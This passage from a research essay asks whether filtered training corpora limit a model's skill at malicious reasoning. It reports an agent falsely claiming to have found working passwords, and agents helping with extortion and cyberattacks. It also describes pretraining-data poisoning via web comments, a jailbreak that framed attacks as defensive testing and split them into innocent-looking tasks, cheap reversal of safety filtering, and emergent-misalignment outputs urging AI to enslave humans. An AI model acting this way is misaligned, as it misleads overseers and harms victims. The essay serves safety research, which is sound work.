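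Some of the increase may also be noise. Most of the 11.1% comes from one test, which uses prompts about gender, race and religion. The share of toxic responses on it rose from 3.4% (±0.6 percentage points) to 4.3% (±0.7). In the toxicity-filter experiments, the model trained on unfiltered C4 scored 3.9% on the same test. With that set of baseline results, the overall increase would be about 6%. A test that counts insults and obscenities also can't show whether a model has become better at planning a fraud.

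The strictest toxicity filter halved the models' toxic output, but it also made them about 5% worse at recognising toxic language after further training on that task.

*What Are They Filtering Out?* measures how much harmful text passes through quality filters. Its two rebuilt filters used different reference sets. The one based on Wikipedia kept 85% of all the sentences tested and at least 90.5% of the harmful ones. The one based on OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from popular Reddit posts, kept 55% of all the sentences and 69.3% of the harmful ones. Filtering therefore increased the share of harmful sentences by about 6% with the Wikipedia filter and 26% with the OpenWebText filter.

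The sample makes this weak evidence that harmful text can look like good text. The researchers used only sentences from pages or passages naming a person they could match to a database, and they counted a sentence as harmful if a word list or toxicity classifier flagged it. "Slave" and "married to" were among the most common matches on one list, so many of the flagged sentences may come from history and biography, which a Wikipedia-based filter would naturally keep.

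### How filters could narrow or widen the skill gap

Quality and toxicity filters could both keep a competent, politely worded malicious plan, but either could remove a crude threat. Filtering would then reduce the amount of malicious text in the corpus but raise the skilled share of what remains. A quality filter would also raise the skilled share of benign text, so the skill gap between malicious and benign text might not change.

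The next table shows two invented cases. Both start with 100 skilled and 9,000 unskilled malicious texts, and 500,000 skilled and 900,000 unskilled benign texts. These are the same proportions as in the earlier example for the selection model.

In case A, the quality filter passes 60% of skilled texts and 20% of unskilled ones, whether benign or malicious. In case B, it passes benign texts at the same rates but only 10% of malicious texts, skilled or not, because malicious text comes mostly from forums and chats that differ greatly from the reference set. In both cases, the toxicity filter then passes 80% of skilled malicious texts, 30% of unskilled malicious texts and all benign texts. The last column shows the ratio of skilled to unskilled texts for benign text, divided by the same ratio for malicious text.

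| Stage | Skilled malicious texts | Unskilled malicious texts | Skilled share of malicious text | Skilled share of benign text | Skill gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 100 | 9,000 | 1.1% | 36% | 50 times |
| Case A, after quality filter | 60 | 1,800 | 3.2% | 63% | 50 times |
| Case A, after both filters | 48 | 540 | 8.2% | 63% | 19 times |
| Case B, after quality filter | 10 | 900 | 1.1% | 63% | 150 times |
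| Case B, after both filters | 8 | 270 | 2.9% | 63% | 56 times |

In case A, the quality filter triples the skilled share of malicious text but leaves the gap unchanged, and the toxicity filter then narrows it. In case B, the quality filter triples the gap, and the toxicity filter then returns it almost to its original size. The skilled share of malicious text rises in both cases, so an increase in that share doesn't show that the gap has narrowed. But the number of skilled malicious texts falls in both cases, by about half in A and by 92% in B.

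Some developers also repeat the best-scoring documents, as the Olmo 3 team did. If skilled malicious texts were among the documents repeated seven times, the training data in case A could contain more copies of them than there were originals. In case B, few of them would score high enough to be repeated.

### What audits of the classifiers found

Case B depends on a bias against the places and styles in which offenders write. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues found some evidence for such a bias. They rebuilt the quality filter OpenAI described for GPT-3 and applied it to articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas tended to score higher.

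They then analysed 10,000 opinion pieces for features associated with a high score. Other things being equal, a piece containing a first- or second-person pronoun scored about 5 points lower out of 100. A first-person account of a crime might lose the same 5 points, but doubling the length of a piece added 9, so making the account about 50% longer would offset the loss. Pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. An offender's choice of subject could therefore affect the score much more than the use of "I", but these pieces came from school newspapers, which provide little evidence about how writing about crime would score.

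Skill in the ordinary sense didn't explain the scores well. Gururangan and colleagues compared them with factual reliability ratings for news sources and with literary prizes, and found that the scores matched neither. Longpre and colleagues likewise found that code, biomedical papers and other academic text got low quality scores, although experts write much of it. Such a filter could discard a skilled malicious text for being technical, but it would discard many skilled benign texts for the same reason.

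The newer classifiers also respond to style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style, telling it to keep the information the same. They scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar ones. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 out of 5, and roughly 5% to 7% of pages, depending on the classifier, went from rejected to accepted. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas.

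Some of the rewritten pages may have been better, since a tidy page is easier to learn from. But human raters also scored the documents an average of 0.77 points lower than the large language model whose judgements such classifiers imitate. The gap may be smaller on ordinary pages, because the researchers chose the 100 documents in this check from those whose scores changed most after rewriting.

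These results suggest that a fraud guide in calm, encyclopedic prose would tend to score higher than the same guide written as a string of forum posts. Lawful experts in security or fraud prevention often write in a similar style to an encyclopedia because they want to teach, but skilled offenders seldom have a reason to. For a quality filter alone, case B therefore seems more realistic than case A, and the filter probably widens the skill gap. Toxicity filters have the opposite effect, so the two kinds of filter together could widen or narrow the gap.

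The classifiers in the 2026 audit can also process only 512 tokens at a time, or a few hundred words, which could matter for long plans. If a developer scores only the start of each page, a document with a respectable introduction could pass regardless of what follows.

### Following a text into the corpus

Most of these studies test one filter at a time, but *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) follows text through a whole pipeline. Its method, HalfLife, estimates the chance that text an attacker posts on the web will end up in a pretraining corpus.

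The study searched 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl snapshot for comment sections. It replaced existing comments with short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the filters used for Olmo 3. It didn't post anything on real sites. Each percentage below is a share of what passed the previous stage.

| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
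| The comment survives when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page passes simple rules on length, repetition, symbols and blocked sites | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

The three filtering stages let through 5.5% of the altered pages. When the original comments stayed in place, 7.2% got through, a difference that Graf and colleagues don't consider significant. Text in automated adverts, by contrast, had essentially no chance of getting through, because the adverts load separately and don't appear in the page that the crawler saves.

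The injected text could affect a model once it was in the training data. In separate experiments, Graf and colleagues trained models on data that included text favouring one company over a rival. When this text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, a base model with 1.3 billion parameters favoured that company in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% without the text. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat and safety examples removed most of the effect, bringing the figures to 54.0% and 51.3% respectively.

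The survival figures can't be applied directly to competent malicious reasoning, because the filters score whole pages. A 37-word comment makes little difference to a long article's score, so the 47.1% pass rate reflects the host pages more than the comments. A well-reasoned comment and a poorly reasoned one on the same page would have almost the same chance of passing. Filters are therefore unlikely to change the skill gap much for short comments, but they could change it a lot for long posts that take up most of a page.

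But the method could be adapted to track skilled harmful text. Researchers could have people rate raw web pages for aim and skill, then run the pages through an open pipeline and record which stage, if any, removed each one. Pass rates for the four groups (skilled malicious, unskilled malicious, skilled benign and unskilled benign) could then replace the invented rates in cases A and B. Matched pairs like the memo and the diary would show whether aim alone changes a text's chances of passing the filters.

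Such a study would measure only the last factor in the selection model, and only for one pipeline. The disagreement between FineWeb-Edu and the DCLM classifier suggests that another pipeline could produce quite different results.

Some developers now also have language models paraphrase web pages before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tested this, about two-thirds of the injected claims survived in a meaningful form, but stranger text, such as strings meant to make a model malfunction, did not. Paraphrasing might preserve a plan's facts but remove its first-person reasoning, especially if the new version is in the style of an encyclopedia. The adapted study could check for this too.

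### What developers disclose

Graf and colleagues could run their study because the Olmo 3 team publishes its filters. Developers of the best-known commercial models have disclosed much less. *What Are They Filtering Out?*, a survey of 55 papers, found no mention of a method for removing harmful text before pretraining in the reports on GPT-4, Claude, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3, though their developers may have used one. Google's report on Gemini mentions safety filtering under the company's own policies, and its report on the Gemma models mentions rules and classifiers, but neither explains what counted as harmful. The survey concludes that developers have become less open about filtering, but it only covers models released up to 2024, so it can't show whether reports on newer models are any better.

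Some older reports gave more detail. According to Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI named the reference sets for GPT-3's quality filter, and DeepMind said it used Google's SafeSearch to filter text for its Chinchilla model. Even then, developers rarely explained why they chose a filter or what effect it had.

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, summarise what Meta disclosed about Llama 3's training data. Meta removed duplicates, personal information and websites with unsafe or adult content. It also counted obscene words to find adult sites missing from its blocklists, and used classifiers to select high-quality text. A politely worded fraud guide on an ordinary website might pass all of these checks.

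Ball and Hackemann also cite a 2024 Financial Times report that Chinese AI companies begin by removing "problematic" information and compiling lists of forbidden keywords, including ones about subverting state power. These lists mainly target political dissent, most of which isn't malicious. They could remove a skilled plan for a coup, but would also remove a historian's account of one.

None of these disclosures includes the shares of skilled and unskilled malicious text that each filter removes. Those figures would settle the question, and a developer could publish them without releasing any of the harmful text or the filters.

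## Does a model need malicious examples to reason well about harm?

A shortage of skilled malicious text limits a model only if it can't learn the same skills from other text or later training. One view is that it can, because harmful reasoning is ordinary reasoning with a different goal. Someone planning a surprise party has to work out who knows what, invent a cover story and keep it consistent. A model that has learned to do this could apply the same skills to a swindle.

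On the view that a model needs malicious examples, it can't learn enough about deception from surprise parties. The guest of honour isn't suspicious, nobody will call the police, and a slip does little harm. A model that had read only about such parties would misjudge what a swindler needs to worry about.

Researchers could decide between them by removing the skilled malicious text from a corpus, keeping everything else, and testing whether a model trained on the result is worse at planning harm. No published study seems to have done this. Several teams have instead removed whole subjects, such as biology relevant to weapons, but a model that then does worse at harmful tasks may only lack facts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan works only if the model gets the facts, the planning and the deception right, and that it has an independent 90% chance of getting each right. The plan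 then works about 73% of the time. If a filter cuts the chance of getting the facts right to 10%, the plan works about 8% of the time, even though the model plans and deceives as well as before.

### Removing a subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text on biology that could be relevant to weapons. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Their strictest filter removed any document containing at least two of the terms. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training.

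They then tested the models on facts that are fairly harmless in themselves but related to dangerous work. The standard multiple-choice test is easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version that never showed the model the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall.

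The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text. That was more than ten times as much as models could resist when researchers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining. But the filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. This suggests they could use facts they hadn't learned, although the questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who had the passage. O'Brien has since written that filtering alone can't make open-weight models safe, partly because an attacker can supply the missing information in the prompt.

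A filter at Anthropic had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and compared pairs of models trained on equal numbers of documents. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the subject fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

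(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

The filtered model showed no significant loss in prose, code or general knowledge. The unfiltered model had learned little about weapons, so there was little for the filter to remove. When the team added a second check, using the classifier that was best at recognising synthetic harmful documents, the model did slightly better on the weapons questions than with no filter at all. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents.

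Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because their models, of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show much ability in a truly dangerous one. They compared dropping whole documents with hiding only the medical tokens inside them. For each filtered model, they estimated how much training compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. The largest model used about 30 times that amount with document filtering and over 7,000 times with token filtering.

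Token filtering may work better because models can learn a lot from small fragments of text. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. A model could learn skilled malicious reasoning in the same way, for example from emails quoted in a court judgment in a fraud case, even if no fraudster wrote any of the documents in the corpus.

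Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also removed medical text, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they added one that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to train on to predict them as well as an unfiltered model did. At about 1 billion parameters, the DETER model needed 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million for a model trained with filtering alone. At 113 million parameters, the difference was only threefold.

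One long novel has more than 100,000 tokens, so that figure seems hard to reconcile with the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood. The results probably differ because the two teams measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers just by learning their style, but it needs facts to answer questions.

In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering did more damage as models grew, even though larger models might be expected to work out a missing subject from related ones. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found the same for models trained on protein sequences in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, models trained without viral proteins got better at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but they improved only 36% as much as models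 trained on everything (the margin of error runs from 13% to 60%). For other proteins, they improved 99% as much. Roughly a third of the improvement on viral proteins therefore carried over from non-viral ones.

Training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for about $80 of computing time, even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that an attack like the one in *Deep Ignorance* would cost under $100 if the attacker already had suitable text. The text may be harder to get than the computing time, since O'Brien and colleagues note that the dataset they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to make.

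### Facts, habits and ways of reasoning

These experiments filtered data by subject, not by the kind of reasoning it contained. A filter for weapons biology removes a harmless textbook chapter along with a terrorist's notes, but keeps a fraudster's diary. The results show that models need data to learn facts, which is consistent with the general-skill view.

Filtering by harmfulness has had less lasting effects. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from Maini and colleagues' *Safety Pretraining* and found that those trained on filtered text didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning any better than the others. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for propensities such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests, which don't require such knowledge.

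Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, likewise find that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, agree, and add that filtering hasn't worked well for niche scientific topics. They also mention a filter that was ineffective for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. These conclusions aren't independent, because Casper helped to write all three works and they draw on many of the same experiments.

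It is hard to say which pattern skilled malicious reasoning would follow. It takes more than a willingness to do harm, since plenty of willing people do it badly, but it isn't a set of facts found in a few documents either. If it depends on special knowledge of victims, accomplices and police, removing the text that contains this knowledge should weaken it. But it may be mostly planning and persuasion, which models can learn from all over the corpus. Casper and colleagues list two closely related questions as unsolved: whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved, and whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without damaging defensive security.

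### Does reasoning carry over?

Early evidence favoured the own-examples view. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) compared models' accuracy on arithmetic problems with how often each number appeared in their training corpus, the Pile. After two worked examples, a 6-billion-parameter model was 78 percentage points more accurate at multiplying the most common tenth of the numbers than the least common tenth. It was over 20 points better at multiplying by 24 than by 23. Even the rarer numbers appeared millions of times, yet the model had not learned a method that worked equally well for any number. However, it was a weak model by current standards.

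In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for the pretraining documents that influenced a model's answers. Removing each document in turn and retraining the model would be impractical for millions of documents, so they used influence functions, which estimate how the answer would change. An influence score of 1 means that the document raises the natural logarithm of the answer's probability by 1, making the answer about 2.7 times as likely.

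"Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models" scored 5 million documents by their influence on how two models, of 7 and 35 billion parameters, each answered 40 factual and 40 simple mathematical questions. The answer to a factual question appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. The answer to a mathematical question almost never did. The influential documents for those questions tended to show a method instead, such as a formula or a piece of code for finding the slope of a line. A document that helped with one slope problem usually helped with others.

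This suggests that a model can learn a procedure and apply it to cases it hasn't seen. But a document's influence carried over only within a task, so documents that helped with slopes didn't generally help with arithmetic. Ruis and colleagues also scored only a sample of the training data, so the model might have relied on rare documents outside that sample, though they give good reasons to think this unlikely.

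Later work also found that transfer can be quite specific. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) describes small-scale pretraining on sequences generated by simple algorithms, in which different kinds of sequence improved different reasoning abilities.

If malicious reasoning works like these mathematical tasks, how well a model can learn it from lawful examples depends heavily on how similar those examples are to the malicious case. An account of an authorised break-in and a plan for a criminal one involve nearly the same procedure, like two slope problems with different numbers. A book on negotiation has much less in common with a plan to defraud a pensioner over several months, and the mathematical results don't show whether a model could generalise from one to the other.

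A better test would keep the subject fixed and change only the aim, using matched pairs like the memo and the diary from the vegetable show. Researchers would add only memos to one model's training text, and the same number of documents, half memos and half diaries, to another's. The experiment by Tice and colleagues, which varied synthetic documents about AI conduct, shows that this kind of controlled change is practical. Researchers would have to ask both models directly to plan the sabotage, to measure capability rather than propensity. If the model trained without the diaries could do so just as well, the general-skill view would be right for that kind of task.

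### What trial and error can add

A model can also acquire adversarial skill without reading about it. In reward-based training, a developer gives the model a task that a program can check, such as getting into a practice computer and reading a hidden file. The model makes many attempts, and the program marks each as a success or a failure. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely, so nobody has to write down the reasoning. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in AI capabilities increasingly come from methods applied after pretraining, including this one.

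The model does need to succeed occasionally, or there is nothing to reward. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. If its chance per attempt is 1 in a million, that falls to 0.1%. Pretraining still matters because it gives the model its initial chance of success. But a developer can start with easier tasks and work up to harder ones, so the corpus may need to supply only rough, beginner-level skill.

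The checking program also rewards a break-in whether the prompt describes a security exercise or a robbery. The model can therefore become a skilled attacker without reading or writing anything from a criminal's standpoint, and a criminal user can supply the aim later.

Claude Mythos Preview's attack on HAWK in July 2026 shows how far a model can go beyond published attacks. HAWK was a method for signing digital messages and a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used the model to find the attack. According to The Hacker News (2026), it relies on a symmetry nobody had exploited before and can recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK in under four hours on one server.

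*Beyond LWE* (2026) estimates that the attack reduces the computation needed to recover a key from a larger version, HAWK-512, from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸. That is about 4 trillion times less computation, but still far more than any existing computer can do. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) records that HAWK left the US standards process on 29 July, the day after the announcement.

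The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* reports that the model needed 60 hours and about $100,000. Claude did most of the work, but people chose the problem and kept the model going. Willison (2026) quotes a researcher's prompts from the same project, about attacking a weakened version of the AES cipher. The researcher complains that models assume such problems are impossible and don't try, and repeatedly refuses to let the model switch to an easier target.

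HAWK was one of several such successes. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tested models on encryption schemes with no known practical attack. Claude Mythos 5 broke at least one version of 61 schemes, and the weakest of the five models listed broke 24. Two models independently found the same attack on one complete, unmodified scheme, which nobody appears to have reported before.

These results show that a model can devise attacks that people haven't already written down, but not that reward-based training supplied a skill the corpus lacked. Anthropic hasn't released a version of the model without that training for comparison. Cryptography is also a poor field in which to look for a gap in the corpus, because cryptographers earn a reputation by breaking schemes and so publish their attacks in full, with the reasoning. A model that had learned from thousands of these papers could break HAWK whether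 or not models need such examples. The research also had a lawful aim, so it doesn't show whether the model would reason equally well towards a harmful one.

### Criminals who use agents

Criminal cases come closer to testing that. Bengio and colleagues report that, according to AI companies' own security analyses, criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools to help with cyberattacks. They also find that the use of AI-generated material in scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or serious these uses are.

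Two cases that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 give some idea of what the attacker and the model each contributed. In the first, disclosed in August, one criminal used Claude Code, a programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money to keep it private. The criminal chose the crime and ran the operation. The agent helped with the break-ins, chose which data to take, suggested how much to demand and wrote threatening messages tailored to each victim, so it contributed some of the judgement as well as the technical work.

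In the second case, from November, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state targeted about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Those people also chose the targets and built the system that directed the agent. The agent sometimes wrongly reported that it had found working passwords, so somebody had to check the results.

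The group got the agent to cooperate by telling it that it was doing defensive testing for a security company and by splitting the attack into tasks that looked innocent. The agent could reason like an honest security tester while the people directing it supplied the malicious aim, so a shortage of text written from a criminal's standpoint would have done little to prevent the attack. The extortion case is better evidence that a model can reason towards an openly harmful end, but nobody has measured how good its judgement about the victims was.

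Unskilled users seem to benefit much less, like the beginners on the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied. This may be partly because many forum members used ordinary chatbots and assistants instead of agents set up to run a whole attack. The difference also suggests that a model's skill helps most when a person knows what to ask for and can recognise a bad answer.

Like studies of convicted offenders, developers' reports can miss people who avoid detection, such as a careful group that splits its work between several services. Developers also can't see how people use open-weight models on their own computers. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have found versions of these models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks.

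### Fast and slow feedback

Most of the successes so far are in computing, where an attacker soon finds out whether an attempt worked. An agent can run a program, read the error message and try again within seconds. Developers can use the same quick checks during training and run thousands of practice machines at once.

A fraud that takes months is harder to learn from by trial and error than an attack on a practice machine. The victim may stop replying because of a suspicious phrase, a warning from a relative or a holiday, and the swindler may never learn which. A mistake in the first week may not matter until the tenth, and the swindler can't start again with the same victim. If each attempt takes three months, the swindler has time for four rounds of learning a year, however many victims they approach at once, while ten-minute attempts on a practice machine would allow 144 rounds a day.

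A developer could speed up the learning by having one model play the victim. But the other model would then learn what fools a simulated victim, which may be quite different from what fools a person. Lawful text is also a weaker substitute here, because the schemes in crime novels don't have to fool a real victim and fraud judgments omit most of the planning. A shortage of malicious examples therefore seems most likely to limit a model's reasoning about long deception.

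Laboratory work also has slow feedback, but the missing text is different. A failed experiment can waste days or weeks, and the cause may be something nobody thought to record, such as how a technician handled a sample. Lawful scientists leave out this tacit knowledge too. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would need much the same practical skill as an honest researcher, so more text by malicious authors would probably add little. We can't tell from the questions O'Brien and colleagues used, because they test knowledge of facts, and the team warns that they don't directly measure the ability to cause biological harm.

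The table gives a rough judgement of how much a model loses from the shortage of malicious examples in each field.

| Task | Skilled lawful writing | Feedback on an attempt | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking software or encryption | Plentiful, often with the reasoning | Seconds to hours, and a program can check it | Small |
| Writing one deceptive message | Plentiful, in advertising, fiction and fraud warnings | Hours or days | Probably small |
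| Deceiving someone for months | Mostly fiction and fragments | Late and hard to interpret | Possibly large |
| Dangerous laboratory work | Plentiful on facts, thin on practical skill | Days to weeks | Small, since honest scientists leave out the same things |

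## What sort of malicious character do models learn from text?

A model learns what wrongdoers are like mostly from its training text. If that text contains plenty of malice but little skilled malice, the wrongdoers the model portrays may also be loud and clumsy. Researchers have brought out malicious characters by fine-tuning models on bad examples, altering their internal activity, and asking them to play villains.

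### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears in a model after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* describes how Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident. In 2025 they reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as they expected. It also generated text saying that AI should enslave humans and advising someone who was fed up with a husband to poison him.

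The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions 20% of the time and to a larger set 5.9% of the time. The original GPT-4o almost never did. Fine-tuning on numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, had a similar effect.

People often call these answers cartoonish because they reveal intentions that a competent wrongdoer would hide, such as enslaving humanity, even in response to a request for a philosophical thought. The answers also tend to name crimes without including a plan for committing them. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about car maintenance and then asked it for ways to make money quickly. Its suggestions included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

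This impression comes partly from the tests. They typically use no more than a few dozen short questions, and one of the standard questions invites villainous answers by asking what the model would do as ruler of the world. Wang and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical, so a model that harmed people through friendly, slightly bad advice could pass. But they also excluded satirical and absurd answers as incoherent, so their figures omit some of the most cartoonish material.

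The fine-tuning data also affects the character. Wang and colleagues compared the effects of fine-tuning on obviously wrong advice, such as never seeing a doctor, and on subtly wrong advice that contained more technical detail. The subtle advice caused slightly more misalignment but made models less likely to recommend crimes or give absurd answers. Models can therefore adopt a less blatant kind of bad character, at least when the examples suggest it.

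Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found that models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could behave quite differently. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and tested them with 3,202 questions covering eight behaviours, including deception and abuse. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that some fine-tuned models that gave harmful answers described themselves as misaligned, while others described themselves as aligned. The models that described themselves as aligned sound more like competent deceivers, but they may just have an inconsistent picture of themselves.

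### Persona features and steering

As a model reads or writes, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. The individual numbers are hard to interpret, so researchers train a second program, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers work out what it represents by reading the texts that activate it most. A persona feature corresponds to a kind of character.

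Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice or insecure code. From 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 whose activity had risen and tested them by steering. Steering changes the activations while the model is writing:

new activations = old activations + strength × feature direction

A positive strength pushes the model towards the character, and a negative one pushes it away. Pushing too hard makes the model produce nonsense, so the team limited incoherent answers to 10%. They selected the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly.

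The strongest of the ten features was the "toxic persona" feature. In web text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, which were usually toxic. In chat logs, it was active on prompts meant to get round a model's rules by giving the model a persona to play. Steering GPT-4o towards this feature made it answer like a comically evil character, and steering misaligned models away from it made them behave better. Several of the other nine features represented sarcasm, and the rest included features for scathing reviews and conflict in fan fiction. None of the ten seems to represent careful planning.

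The researchers' explanation is that pretraining teaches the model many characters, some of them bad. Bad advice is more likely to come from a bad character, so fine-tuning on it strengthens that character, and the model also shows the rest of the character's behaviour. This doesn't seem to require safety training, since a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests became misaligned to a similar degree.

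Not everyone accepts this explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that the effect depends on the fine-tuning data and is predictable from how the base model represents text, without any change of persona. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect brittle. Misaligned models seemed to recover after very few good examples, but the apparent recovery was largely due to a difference in length between the good and bad examples.

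*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) examined when a model acquires such characters. It adapted a method from *Persona Vectors* (2025), in which a model writes as an evil character and as a harmless one, and the difference between the average activations for each gives an "evil" direction. In Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model, a working "evil" direction could be extracted after only 0.22% of pretraining, and a direction from that early stage could still steer the finished assistant. Humour, by contrast, had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

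Moskvoretskii and colleagues say evil arrives early because it is "shallow and ubiquitous online". They didn't count evil documents, but their explanation is consistent with a corpus that contains plenty of crude malice. Their example of an evil answer advises someone who has found a neighbour's wallet to keep the cash and return the wallet empty. A model can learn to give such advice without learning much about crime.

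### Tracing the villain to web pages

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the kind of text behind these features. They first fine-tuned four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3) on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The advice came from the datasets of *Thought Crime* (2025), an earlier study of emergent misalignment. This fine-tuning made 17% to 35% of the models' answers misaligned. Models fine-tuned on good advice about the same subjects almost never gave misaligned answers.

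The team then chose about 30 features per model that had become more active and looked relevant, and used them to steer models that were still aligned. About one in five features caused misalignment. The strongest, which the team named "Harmful Jailbreak Persona", made 62% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned, far more than any fine-tuning had. The answers described the model as a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans in cynical language, though some called the plans hypothetical. Steering with randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

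Next, Vetter and colleagues ran a million web documents through the models and ranked them by how strongly they activated each of 23 features that had caused misalignment. The documents came from the Common Crawl part of Dolma 3, with equal numbers from each of 24 topics. The 1,000 documents that activated each feature most showed several recurring patterns:

- Some were about villains, including role-play and descriptions of fictional characters on fan sites.
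- Others dealt with domination and coercive control. They included first-person accounts of abuse, and reports of vigilantes who presented violence as self-defence.
- The sarcasm features responded to mockery and cynical criticism on almost any subject.
- Features linked to jailbreaks responded to text about exploiting or getting round restrictions.

Most of the top documents were blog posts, opinion pieces on political or moral subjects, and fan pages. A fan page usually describes a villain from the outside, as a court's fraud judgment describes a fraudster, and mockery doesn't have to involve a plan. Much of this text therefore wouldn't count as competent malicious reasoning, although the researchers didn't rate it for skill.

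They then tested whether the documents could make a model misaligned. For one feature in each of three models, they selected 1,000 suitable documents and paired each with a question it might answer. One version kept the human writing but removed web clutter. For another, GPT-4o mini wrote a new question and answer, using each document only as a starting point. The table compares the highest misalignment rate from each method for Gemma 3.

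| What the researchers did to Gemma 3 | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned it on good medical advice | 0% | 1.3% |
| Fine-tuned it on subtly harmful medical advice | 35% | 5.4% |
| Steered it with the strongest feature | 62.1% | 9.6% |
| Fine-tuned it on human-written documents | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Fine-tuned it on synthetic pairs from the same feature's documents | 10.4% | 9.6% |

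The 4.6% was the highest rate that human-written documents produced in any of the three models, and it came with a lot of incoherence. Synthetic pairs worked better, even across models. Gemma 2 reached 10.8% when trained on pairs derived from Gemma 3's documents. The content mattered as well as the format, since synthetic pairs based on random documents made only 4.0% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned. Each rate comes from 240 answers to eight questions, so 4.6% is 11 answers and 10.4% is 25.

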